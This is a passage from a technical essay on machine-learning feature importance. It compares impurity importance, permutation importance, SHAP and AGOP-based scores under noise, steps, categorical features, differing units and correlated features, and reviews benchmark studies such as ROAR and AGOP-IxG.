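Impurity importance also favours features with many possible splits. The training algorithm tries every possible split and keeps the best one, so a feature with more splits is more likely to have one that fits the noise well. A yes-or-no feature has only one possible split, an unordered feature with four categories has seven, and one with 20 categories has 524,287.

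Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested impurity importance on 120 data points with a yes-or-no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous feature and those with many categories. When the researchers made the outcome depend only on the two-category feature, with a 0.3 probability of "yes" in one category and 0.7 in the other, impurity importance still failed to identify that feature.

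Permutation importance did better, ranking the correct feature first in 93% of 1,000 simulations. But when the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, it did so in only 19%, about the same as picking one of the five features at random. The irrelevant features had average scores close to zero, but the scores varied more for features with many categories. Strobl and colleagues recommend a forest that chooses features by a significance test and draws each tree's data without replacement. With this forest, permutation importance ranked the correct feature first in 99% of the simulations in the easier case and 37% in the harder one.

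The second source of bias is that impurity importance uses the same data that the tree was trained on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that if every feature is noise and the tree grows until each leaf is pure, the importances add up to the full variance of the outcome. They prove that the expected total importance of noise features is at most proportional to

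D · ln(nd) / m

where n is the number of data points, d the number of features and m the smallest number of points allowed in a leaf. Deep trees with small leaves are therefore the most vulnerable.

Li and colleagues also show that a feature's impurity importance is the covariance between the outcome and the feature's contribution along each data point's path. In the first tree above, cough contributes +40 for patients with both symptoms. These patients have an outcome of 80 and make up a quarter of the data, so cough's importance is 40 × 80/4 = 800. One can compute the same covariance on data that the tree didn't train on, where a noise feature's contributions are unrelated to the outcome. This correction often improved the detection of relevant features by 5% to 10%. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers another correction that takes almost no extra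 time.

In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) prove that a feature's impurity importance, divided by the variance of the outcome, equals the training R² of a regression that uses only the splits on that feature. Their method, MDI+, adds the raw feature to this regression, penalises large coefficients and predicts each data point from a fit that leaves that point out. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the method to single predictions.

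In one of their simulations, six of 100 features affected the outcome. These six were correlated with 44 irrelevant features, and the other 50 were independent noise. When the correlation was high and the signal weak, impurity importance and TreeSHAP both ranked the independent noise features above the six relevant ones. The correlated features compete for the same splits, which leaves more splits for the noise. MDI+ and permutation importance ranked the relevant features first.

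They also tested the methods on 5,000 genes in 472 cancer cell lines. MDI+ ranked every previously identified predictor of drug response in the top five for its drug, except the gene MDM2, which it ranked 17th. TreeSHAP ranked MDM2 30th, impurity importance ranked it 35th and permutation importance ranked it 53rd.

These results are about finding the features that are related to the outcome in the world. If a forest has split on noise, its predictions depend on noise, so a score that gives noise features some importance describes the forest accurately. MDI+ describes a modified model, which was usually more accurate than the original forest in these experiments. The AGOP would also give importance to noise features if a smooth model had overfitted, because the model's predictions would change with those features. But it doesn't favour features with many possible splits, since a smooth model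 doesn't choose splits.

### Why a tree has no useful AGOP

A tree's output is constant within each leaf's region, so its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists. The AGOP of any tree is therefore a zero matrix, however accurate the tree is. The same is true of random forests and ordinary boosted trees, because they add up the outputs of many trees, and a sum of piecewise constant functions is also piecewise constant.

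When a model combines steps with smooth parts, the AGOP can give a misleading ranking, which is harder to notice than a matrix of zeros. For example, if f equals 0.1x_2, plus 1 when x_1 is above 0.5, the AGOP diagonal is (0, 0.01), so x_2 ranks first. But if both features are uniform on [0, 1], x_1 accounts for over 99% of the variance in f. Similarly, the AGOPs of xRFM's local models don't include jumps between groups.

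A smooth approximation to a step has the opposite problem. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − ½)))

This sigmoid rises from near 0 to near 1 around x = ½, and a larger s makes it steeper. Its slope is f′ = s·f(1 − f). Changing the variable of integration from x to f gives the mean squared slope:

∫ (f′)² dx = s ∫ f(1 − f) df ≈ s/6

The approximation is good if s is at least about 10, because f then covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The variance of the output is about ¼ − 1/s. About 99% of the mean squared slope comes from inputs within 3/s of the midpoint, so the last column shows how often a sample of 1,000 has no points in that interval.

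| Steepness s | Mean squared slope | Output variance | Chance of missing the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.151 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 0.240 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.249 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 0.250 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 16,667 | 0.250 | 94% |
| Exact step | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

The last two functions make almost identical predictions, but their mean squared slopes are 16,667 and 0. In a sample of 1,000 points, the AGOP entry for s = 100,000 is usually close to zero, but a single point at the midpoint, where the slope is 25,000, would raise it to at least 625,000. The variance hardly changes across the last few rows, and a tree with one split at ½ has an impurity importance of 0.25.

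This also matters for neural networks when the outcome depends on a threshold, such as a legal age limit. If a network learns the threshold well, its output will be very steep there. The AGOP entry for age then mostly reflects how sharply the network has fitted the threshold and whether any data points fall in that steep region.

### Measuring slopes over longer steps

Baptista and colleagues replace the zero gradients with difference quotients, which compare the forest's outputs at x_j + t and x_j − t. The result depends heavily on t. For a single jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, the quotient is 1/(2t) for inputs within t of the jump and zero elsewhere. Its mean square is therefore 1/(2t), which is 5 for t = 0.1 and 500 for t = 0.001.

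A similar problem arises when a tree approximates a smooth function. Suppose the function is f(x) = x on [0, 1] and the tree has ten equal steps. The true mean squared slope is 1. With t = 0.05, the two evaluation points are one step apart, and the estimate is 0.9. With t = 0.001, fewer than 2% of inputs are close enough to a jump to give a nonzero quotient, but each of those quotients is 50, so the estimate is 45. If t is too small, the score can therefore be far too high on a large sample and zero on a small sample that has no inputs near a jump.

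TrIM uses Mondrian forests, which choose the feature and position of each split at random, without using the outcome. It fits a forest, estimates the AGOP from difference quotients, multiplies the inputs by a rescaled version of this matrix, and fits a new forest to the result. The new splits can use combinations of features, and features with steeper slopes get more splits.

Baptista and colleagues prove that the estimated matrix converges to the EGOP of the true function if that function is smooth and the inputs have a positive density. For sufficiently smooth functions, the step size t must shrink more slowly than the forest's regions, so that each difference quotient spans more and more of the forest's jumps. The guaranteed rate is slow; with five features, halving the error bound takes about 1,600 times as much data.

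The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. In four simulations with five features and two relevant directions, the estimated directions got closer to the true ones as the sample grew from 100 to 3,200 points. The new forest predicted better than the original in all four, and nearly as well as one that used the true matrix. Steps of 0.1 to 0.4 worked best, while 0.025 and 1.0 did poorly. The inputs were between 0 and 1, so with a step of 1.0, both of the points being compared are outside the data.

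Using only the diagonal of the matrix gave better predictions in small samples when the relevant directions were single features. With 800 or more points, the full matrix did about as well. In simulations with 50 features, TrIM needed several rounds and had trouble with one of the four functions. On the real datasets, it consistently beat the plain Mondrian forest and was competitive with standard random forests.

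These experiments test whether the matrix improves predictions and finds the right directions, but they don't compare its feature rankings with those from impurity importance or TreeSHAP. The theory treats the forest as an approximation of a smooth function, so the matrix estimates that function's slopes, which the forest doesn't have. If the true function contains a jump, the estimate has no finite limit as t shrinks.

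### Categorical features

All the real datasets in the TrIM experiments had numerical features. Categorical features are harder for the AGOP because they have no values between categories. Software often converts a categorical feature into one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column for the row's category and 0 in the others. The derivative with respect to the Fresno column then measures how the prediction changes when that column increases slightly and the Oakland column stays the same, which doesn't correspond to any real change in a house's location.

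A yes-or-no feature x takes only the values 0 and 1, so the data don't constrain what a model does between them. For example, the function x has a slope of 1 at both values, while 3x² − 2x³ has a slope of 0 at both. Their AGOP entries are therefore 1 and 0, although the two functions give the same output for every possible input. Difference quotients have the same problem with a tree that splits such a feature at 0.5, because any step t below 0.5 gives zero.

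One-hot columns also make the AGOP diagonal ambiguous. Suppose a linear model has weights of 1, 2 and 3 on the columns for three cities. Subtracting 2 from every weight and adding 2 to the intercept changes no prediction, because exactly one of the columns is always 1. But the diagonal changes from (1, 4, 9) to (1, 0, 1). The full AGOP matrix M can resolve this, because M_aa + M_bb − 2M_ab is the mean squared slope for moving between cities a and b. For the first and third cities, it is 4 in both versions, the square of the difference between their weights.

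For nonlinear models and trees, switching the category and recording the change in the output is safer. In the first tree above, switching cough changes the score by 80 for patients with fever and by 0 for the others, so the mean squared change is 3,200. In the second tree, the changes are 90 and 10, so the mean squared change is 4,100. For fever, the mean squared change is 3,200 in both trees. Unlike impurity importance, this measure rises when cough gains influence and doesn't depend on the order of the splits.

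The mean squared change can also be put on the same scale as the scores for numerical features. If the features are independent and a share p of patients have the symptom, p(1 − p) times the mean squared change equals the total Sobol index times the variance of the output. For cough, this product is 800 in the first tree and 1,025 in the second. For a numerical feature in a smooth model, the Poincaré constant times the AGOP entry gives only an upper bound on the same quantity, so a chart that shows both kinds of score could make numerical features look more important than they are.

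## What happens when features are correlated or measured in different units?

Most of the examples so far have used independent features on similar scales. A real table may have income in dollars next to age in years, and several columns with almost the same information. Units affect the AGOP far more than the other scores, and correlation is a problem for all of them.

### Changing the units

Suppose a credit model's output rises by 0.00001 for each extra dollar of income and by 0.01 for each extra year of age. The AGOP diagonal is then 10⁻¹⁰ for income and 10⁻⁴ for age, so age scores a million times higher. Recording income in thousands of dollars doesn't change the model's predictions, but it multiplies income's slope by 1,000 and its AGOP entry by a million, so the two features tie.

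Changing a feature's units doesn't affect SHAP values or permutation importance, because they compare the model's outputs for different people, and those outputs don't depend on the units. Impurity importance doesn't change either, because a split at 50,000 when income is in dollars separates the same people as a split at 50 when it is in thousands of dollars. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley rule to a model's accuracy and note that the resulting scores are unchanged by any invertible transformation of a feature, such as taking logarithms. For the AGOP, no single factor converts scores for income into scores for log income. The slope in log income is income times the slope in income, so switching to logarithms gives people with high incomes more weight.

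The eigenvectors change too. The AGOP of the earlier function (x_1² + x_2²)/2 had two equal eigenvalues. If we measure x_1 in a unit ten times as large, its diagonal entry becomes 100 times that of x_2, and the leading eigenvector points along x_1.

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a fixed model, this multiplies each diagonal entry M_jj by the variance of x_j. If income has a standard deviation of $30,000 and age one of 15 years, the entries become 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.15² = 0.0225. Income now ranks first, with an entry four times that of age, whatever the original units.

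This remedy assumes that one standard deviation of income is comparable to one standard deviation of age, and that a slope measured for tiny changes still holds over a change that large. It also makes the score depend on the spread of the sample. Adding one person with an income of $1 billion to a sample of 10,000 raises the standard deviation of income to about $10 million, which multiplies income's score by more than 100,000. If the model is linear, the mean absolute SHAP value of income rises too, but only about eightfold.

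Standardising before training can also change the model itself. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) proves that rescaling a feature doesn't change how much good linear models rely on it, but the proof assumes training without a penalty on large weights. A feature in large units needs a large weight, so a penalty shrinks its weight more. An RFM is also sensitive to units, since its first round treats a difference of 1 as equally large in every feature. Multiplying M_jj by the feature's variance after training adjusts for units without changing the model.

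Raw slopes are sometimes the right choice, as with the pixels of an image, which already share a unit. They are also useful for estimating how measurement error affects the output. If each feature has an independent measurement error with known variance s_j², the expected squared error in the output is approximately the sum of s_j²M_jj. Here the natural scale for each feature is the size of its measurement error, not its spread across the population.

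### Two identical features

Standardising doesn't help with correlation. Let x_1 and x_2 be identical in every row, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be

f = x_1 + 10(x_1 − x_2) = 11x_1 − 10x_2

The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so the output equals x_1. The table assumes the true outcome is also x_1, so the model has no error.

| Score | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 11 | 10 |
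| AGOP diagonal | 121 | 100 |
| Marginal SHAP value | 11x_1 | −10x_2 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 242 | 200 |
| Conditional SHAP value | x_1/2 | x_1/2 |
| Shapley effect | ½ | ½ |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |

The marginal SHAP values follow from the earlier formula for linear models, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that this formula also holds when features are correlated. At x_1 = x_2 = 1 the values are 11 and −10, which add up to the output of 1. For the conditional SHAP values, knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever is added first gets the full credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among rows with the same values of the other features. Here that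 leaves every value unchanged, so both scores are zero.

A tree trained on these data would find the same splits for both features. Their impurity importances would add up to about 1, and the division between them would depend on how the software breaks ties.

The data don't rule out the extreme coefficient of 10, since any other number in its place gives the same predictions. Training a linear model on these data by gradient descent gives both weights identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. The AGOP diagonal then partly reflects the starting weights. Weight decay gradually removes the difference and leads to weights of about ½ each. Nearly identical features cause a similar problem in ordinary least squares. With a correlation of 0.999, the standard errors of the two coefficients are about 22 times as large as with no correlation.

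### Weighting the gradient by the covariance

The information needed to resolve the duplicate example is in the AGOP's off-diagonal entry, not on its diagonal. That entry is −110, which shows that the two effects nearly cancel when both features rise together. Combining the AGOP with the features' covariance matrix V, whose entries are all 1 in this example, uses that information.

Multiplying the gradient g = (11, −10) by V gives (1, 1). For a linear model, these are the covariances of each feature with the output. Multiplying by the gradient again gives gᵀVg = 1, the true variance of the output. Averaged over the data, this quantity is

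(1/n) Σ g_iᵀVg_i = Σ V_jk M_jk

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of features j and k, including j = k. In the example it is 121 + 100 − 110 − 110 = 1. If the features are uncorrelated, only the terms V_jj M_jj remain, which are the standardised diagonal entries. Covariance weighting therefore extends standardising to correlated features.

The covariance-weighted result equals the variance of the output only for linear models. For jointly normal features, it is never below the variance. But a covariance matrix captures only linear relationships. Let x_1 be standard normal, let x_2 = x_1² in every row, and let f = x_1 + 10(x_1² − x_2). The output again equals x_1 on all real data, so its variance is 1. But the covariance between x_1 and x_2 is zero, so the weighting ignores their dependence and gives 601. Computing the covariance from nearby points would fix this, because the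 slope of f with respect to x_1 along the curve x_2 = x_1² is 1 everywhere, but it requires choosing how close the points must be.

### Is the score about the function or the data?

The AGOP diagonal, saliency, marginal SHAP and permutation importance all describe the function correctly in the duplicate example. If x_1 rises by 1 and x_2 stays the same, the output rises by 11. The conditional scores and covariance weighting describe how the output varies across real rows, where x_1 and x_2 always change together.

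If x_1 and x_2 are readings from two thermometers in the same tank, and one thermometer drifts by a degree, the prediction will be off by 10 or 11. The AGOP diagonal shows this sensitivity, while the conditional SHAP values make the model look like a harmless average. But the values 11 and −10 don't help explain why predictions differ between tanks.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version of SHAP is right in principle. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, even if the real-world quantities they represent affect each other, so the missing inputs should be drawn from their marginal distribution. In their example, the model is f = x_1, where x_1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x_2 is a copy of x_1. The conditional SHAP value of x_2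 is ¼ or −¼, although the model ignores x_2.

Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional version. The conditional average is the closest to the full model in mean squared error of all functions that use only the known features, and it never requires impossible inputs. In their experiments, though, they sample from the marginal distribution.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they test it on two tasks:

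- **Loans.** They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with marginal values.
- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes.

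The loan result was almost guaranteed. Setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could have done better. The gene result is more informative, because a lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. But when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, the marginal values also improved. Changing the model can therefore bring some of the same improvement as changing the score.

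Like marginal Shapley values, the AGOP gives no importance to a feature the model doesn't use, since that feature's entry is always zero. This can be a disadvantage in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on four features and left out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features the model uses. The same effect could reveal that a lender's model depends on race through postcode even if race is not an input, which neither the AGOP nor marginal SHAP can reveal.

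*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which measures how the prediction would change if someone changed the feature in the real world and that change affected other features. People often want to know this, but computing it requires knowing which features affect which others.

### Shapley effects with dependent features

The same issue affects the scores that divide up variance. Iooss and Prieur consider f = x_1, where x_1 and an unused feature x_2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. The Shapley effects are

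Sh_1 = 1 − ρ²/2 and Sh_2 = ρ²/2

With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley score of the unused feature x_2 is 40% of the variance, while its AGOP entry is zero. The earlier guarantee that a small AGOP entry implies a small Shapley score therefore fails for dependent features. The total Sobol index is 1 − ρ² for x_1 and zero for x_2, because it measures only the variance that remains once the other features are known.

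*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) explains the difference in terms of shared variance. When two correlated features can both account for the same part of the output's variance, squared standardised coefficients count that part twice, a measure of what each feature adds to the other omits it, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A Shapley effect alone therefore can't show whether the model uses a feature or the feature is merely correlated with one it uses.

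### Permutation and impossible inputs

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows unlike any in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy as features and would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x_1 to x_5 all had a weight of 1, and x_9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked these two above x_3, x_4 and x_5, and often above x_9. It still ranked the features correctly for linear models.

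This happens because shuffling one of two correlated features forces the model to extrapolate. Suppose the outcome depends only on x_1, and x_1 and x_2 usually rise together. Shuffling x_2 might turn the row (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), which is in a corner with no data. Some trees in the forest group that corner with the low rows and others with the high rows, so the average prediction shifts even though x_2 has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks' predictions in such corners also vary a lot from one training run to the next.

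Permuting conditionally, or retraining the model without the feature, avoids the empty corners. These alternatives agreed with each other in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, but they measure what a feature adds to the other features, not how heavily the model weights it. In the same ten-feature example, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculate that the correct conditional score of x_1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x_2 rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight is still 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation can therefore substantially understate the importance of correlated features. In the duplicate example, conditional permutation gives a score of zero to both of the model's only two features. Hooker and Mentch suggest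 removing correlated features in pairs as well as one at a time.

Borgonovo and colleagues also found a pattern like the 11 and −10 example in real data. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data, where prices are in thousands of dollars. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. Highway access, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate, had SHAP values as low as about −400 across the houses. The SHAP calculation used inputs for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000.

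Permutation importance had similar problems on this model. The share of land zoned for large lots scored about 220, well above the total variance of house prices (84). To restrict the shuffling, Borgonovo and colleagues converted each feature to a normal scale, predicted it from the others, and shuffled only the prediction errors. The score fell to 0.72. Another restricted method gave 54, so the feature's importance remains unclear. Their random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest's predictions can't go beyond the range of the training outcomes. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has distorted a model's permutation scores.

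The AGOP avoids the empty corners, but its partial derivatives still describe small steps off the data, in directions that the training data may barely constrain. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a similar score to the standardised AGOP diagonal. Their score averages squared slopes over short intervals and multiplies the result by the feature's variance. In the ten-feature example, it gave equal scores to all five features with a weight of 1, whether or not x_1 and x_2 were correlated. As they note, the scores ignore the correlation, but they also match the model's weights.

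### Features that only cancel noise

A feature that has no relation to the outcome can also improve a model's predictions if it is correlated with another feature. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that age explains.

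Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two features. The outcome z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and η is independent noise:

x_1 = z + η and x_2 = η

The model f = x_1 − x_2 recovers z perfectly. Feature x_2 is pure noise and carries no information about z on its own. But without it, the best rule is the sign of x_1, which is right only 84% of the time if η is standard normal. The scores in that case are as follows.

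| Score | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| AGOP diagonal times variance | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP value | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute conditional SHAP value | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values as marginal SHAP. Wilming and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model, but they are right that the suppressor gets a non-zero score.

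They also warn that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. This is partly due to the features' units. In their two-feature model, multiplying each squared weight by its feature's variance always ranks the informative feature first, although only narrowly when the noise is strong.

Only the last row of the table, the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix as in the duplicate example, gives the suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues call this the Pattern approach. They argue that a score is fit for most practical purposes only if a non-zero value implies that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. A scientist who used the AGOP to look for causes of the disease might waste time studying age. An auditor might accuse the model of treating people differently by age when it uses age only to remove age's effect from blood pressure.

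These are good reasons not to read the AGOP as a list of features related to the outcome, but the requirement is too strict as a general definition of importance. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the outcome is x_1x_2. Together the two features determine the outcome completely, but neither is associated with it alone, so a score that meets the requirement must give zero to both. Haufe and colleagues themselves list finding unknown interactions between genes as one purpose of these methods. Newer versions of Pattern work with nonlinear models, but no score for single features can meet the requirement and also detect an interaction of this kind.

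Assigning importance to the suppressor is also correct if the goal is to describe what the model computes. If the instrument that records x_2 fails, the predictions get worse, and the AGOP entry of 1 reflects this dependence. Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy also assign importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues therefore conclude that such tests can't validate explanations. The tests can still show that the model's accuracy depends on a feature, even though they can't show that the feature is related to the outcome.

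## What have direct comparisons on tables and images found?

Studies that compare the AGOP with other importance scores have evaluated them using planted features, deletion and insertion tests, and a test called ROAR. The tests use different standards for a good explanation, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### How the tests work

A planted-feature benchmark uses artificial data in which the experimenter chose the features that determine the outcome. A good explanation should give most of the credit to those features. However, the experimenter only knows the rule behind the data, and a trained model may have learned a different one.

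Deletion and insertion tests check an explanation against changes in the model's output. On images, the deletion test removes pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and records how quickly the score rises. But half-deleted images look unlike anything in the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that this makes it hard to tell whether the score drops because the removed pixels mattered or because the model was not trained on such images.

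ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deals with this by training a new model:

1. Rank the features of every training and test input by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of them with uninformative values.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data. A larger drop counts in favour of the ranking.

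ROAR trains a new model on the altered inputs, so they no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. But the new model can learn to use other features. If x_2 is a copy of x_1 and the original model uses only x_1, a faithful ranking puts x_1 first, yet removing x_1 doesn't reduce accuracy because the new model uses x_2 instead. Hama and colleagues add that ROAR measures which features matter for accuracy, not which ones matter for a particular prediction.

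Another problem when each image loses different pixels is that the pattern of removal can reveal the class. A method that removes exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7 leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, which the new network can learn to recognize.

ROAR may also favour smooth maps. In a test on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the pixels chosen by DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients didn't reduce accuracy until 70% of the image's pixels were gone. GradCAM, whose maps are smoother, scored much better, and smoothing the maps of the paper's own method raised its score to about the same level. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels probably has little effect on accuracy even if they are important.

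### A local score built from the AGOP

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on tables. The AGOP-based method isn't the diagonal but a local explanation that uses the full matrix. It builds on input times gradient, which multiplies the slope in each feature by the feature's value or its distance from the mean. AGOP-IxG multiplies the gradient by the AGOP first:

e_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · (M_K g)_j

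Here g is the gradient of the predicted class's raw score at the input x, and x̄_j is the training mean of feature j. M_K is the AGOP rebuilt from only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest. The final score for feature j is |e_j| as a share of the total.

Multiplying the gradient by the AGOP matrix M shrinks it along directions with small eigenvalues, on the idea that these contain mostly noise. If M is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.16, two features with equal slopes get scores in a ratio of 25 to 1. AGOP-Weighted, the saliency method from Katakam's image study, would give a ratio of 5 to 1 because it uses the square root of the diagonal.

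This filter can also distort a local explanation. Suppose a model equals x_1 + x_2 for half the inputs and x_1 for the other half. The AGOP then has diagonal entries of 1 and 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.5. At an input from the second half, the gradient is (1, 0), but the filtered gradient is (1, 0.5), so x_2 gets credit for a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

Rare features lose credit too, as they do with AGOP-Weighted. In the earlier example, feature A has a slope of 1 for one input in 100, and feature B has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. At an input where A matters, the filtered slopes are almost equal, at 0.0104 for A and 0.0100 for B.

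### Three tasks with planted features

Katakam generated 5,000 rows for each task, with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding some random noise. The scores are as follows:

- **Linear:** three weighted sums of the first five features.
- **Sparse:** sin(x_0) + x_1², x_2x_3 + x_4, and cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3².
- **Interaction:** x_0x_1 + x_2, x_3x_4 + x_5, and x_0x_3 + x_1x_4.

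The remaining 14 or 15 features are pure noise. For each task, Katakam trained a neural network with four hidden layers and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the "true" attributions, and the share of credit given to noise features. SHAP here means DeepSHAP.

| Method | Correlation, linear | Correlation, sparse | Correlation, interaction | Noise share, linear | Noise share, sparse | Noise share, interaction |
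|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 17% | 62% | 63% |

AGOP-IxG had the highest correlation and the lowest noise share on every task, although its lead over SHAP on the sparse task was tiny. On a third measure, how many of the top features are correct, LIME was slightly ahead on the linear task and SHAP by 0.001 on the sparse one. AGOP-IxG took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, while SHAP took about 33 seconds.

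The correlations look low partly because a perfect score is impossible. In the linear task, 15 features have a true attribution of zero, and no method gives all of them the same score. Even a method that ranks the other five perfectly can reach only 0.76, so 0.707 is a good result. Each class score in the nonlinear tasks involves only two to four features. If the true attributions use only the correct class's score, the highest possible correlation on the sparse task is 0.52 for one class and 0.62 for the other two. AGOP-IxG and SHAP may be nearly tied there because both are close to that maximum.

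The definition of "true" attribution is a bigger problem. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defines it as input times gradient, computed on the score function that generated the labels, which favours methods of the same form. For example, if the score is x_0x_1 + x_2 and the features are independent with mean zero, the "true" attributions at the input (1, 1, 0.8) are 1, 1 and 0.8. The exact SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, because SHAP splits the product between x_0 and x_1. The benchmark would therefore count a correct SHAP ranking as an error. Similarly, x_3² at x_3 = 1 has a "true" attribution of 2, but its SHAP value is 0 if x_3 has variance 1.

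However, this can't explain the whole advantage of AGOP-IxG. On the linear task, AGOP-IxG beat SHAP even though the true attribution, the weight times the distance from the mean, is also the SHAP value for independent features. Plain input times gradient has exactly the favoured form, but it did worse than SHAP on all three tasks. So the AGOP filter seems to remove noise from the gradients.

But some of that noise may be part of what the network computes. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly, including rows that random noise had pushed into the wrong class, but only about 85% of the test rows. Perfect accuracy on noisy labels is a sign of memorisation, though Katakam concludes that the gap between training and test accuracy is irreducible. The network probably uses the noise features to memorise. If so, the 46% and 54% of credit that input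 times gradient gives to those features may describe the network fairly well, and AGOP-IxG may recover the planted rule by hiding what the network does. Katakam scored only correctly classified rows, partly to avoid this problem, but a network can respond to noise features and still predict the right class.

The ranking of the other methods also depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) used planted features in models that estimate how much a treatment would help each person. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave nearly identical results, and permutation did substantially worse. But in Katakam's experiments, SHAP beat Integrated Gradients on every task.

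### ROAR on two real tables

Katakam then ran ROAR on Adult Income, which has 104 columns and is used to predict whether a person has a high income, and on a table of credit card customers with 23 columns. For each method, Katakam averaged the local scores into one ranking, replaced up to half of the columns with their means and retrained the network. The same columns were replaced in every row, so the pattern of removal couldn't reveal the class.

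The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns removed, from 0 to 50%, and lower is better. On Adult Income, the areas range from 0.394 for Integrated Gradients to 0.401 for AGOP-IxG, which came last. On the credit data, they range from 0.374 for LIME to 0.383 for input times gradient, with AGOP-IxG third. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features.

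That may be too generous to AGOP-IxG on Adult Income. Dividing the areas by 0.5 gives an average accuracy of 78.8% for Integrated Gradients and 80.1% for AGOP-IxG. The network was 81.5% accurate with all columns, and about 75% of the people in the data have the lower income, so a model could be about 75% accurate without any useful columns. The gap of 1.3 percentage points is therefore about a fifth of the range from 75% to 81.5%, and several times larger than the variation between seeds.

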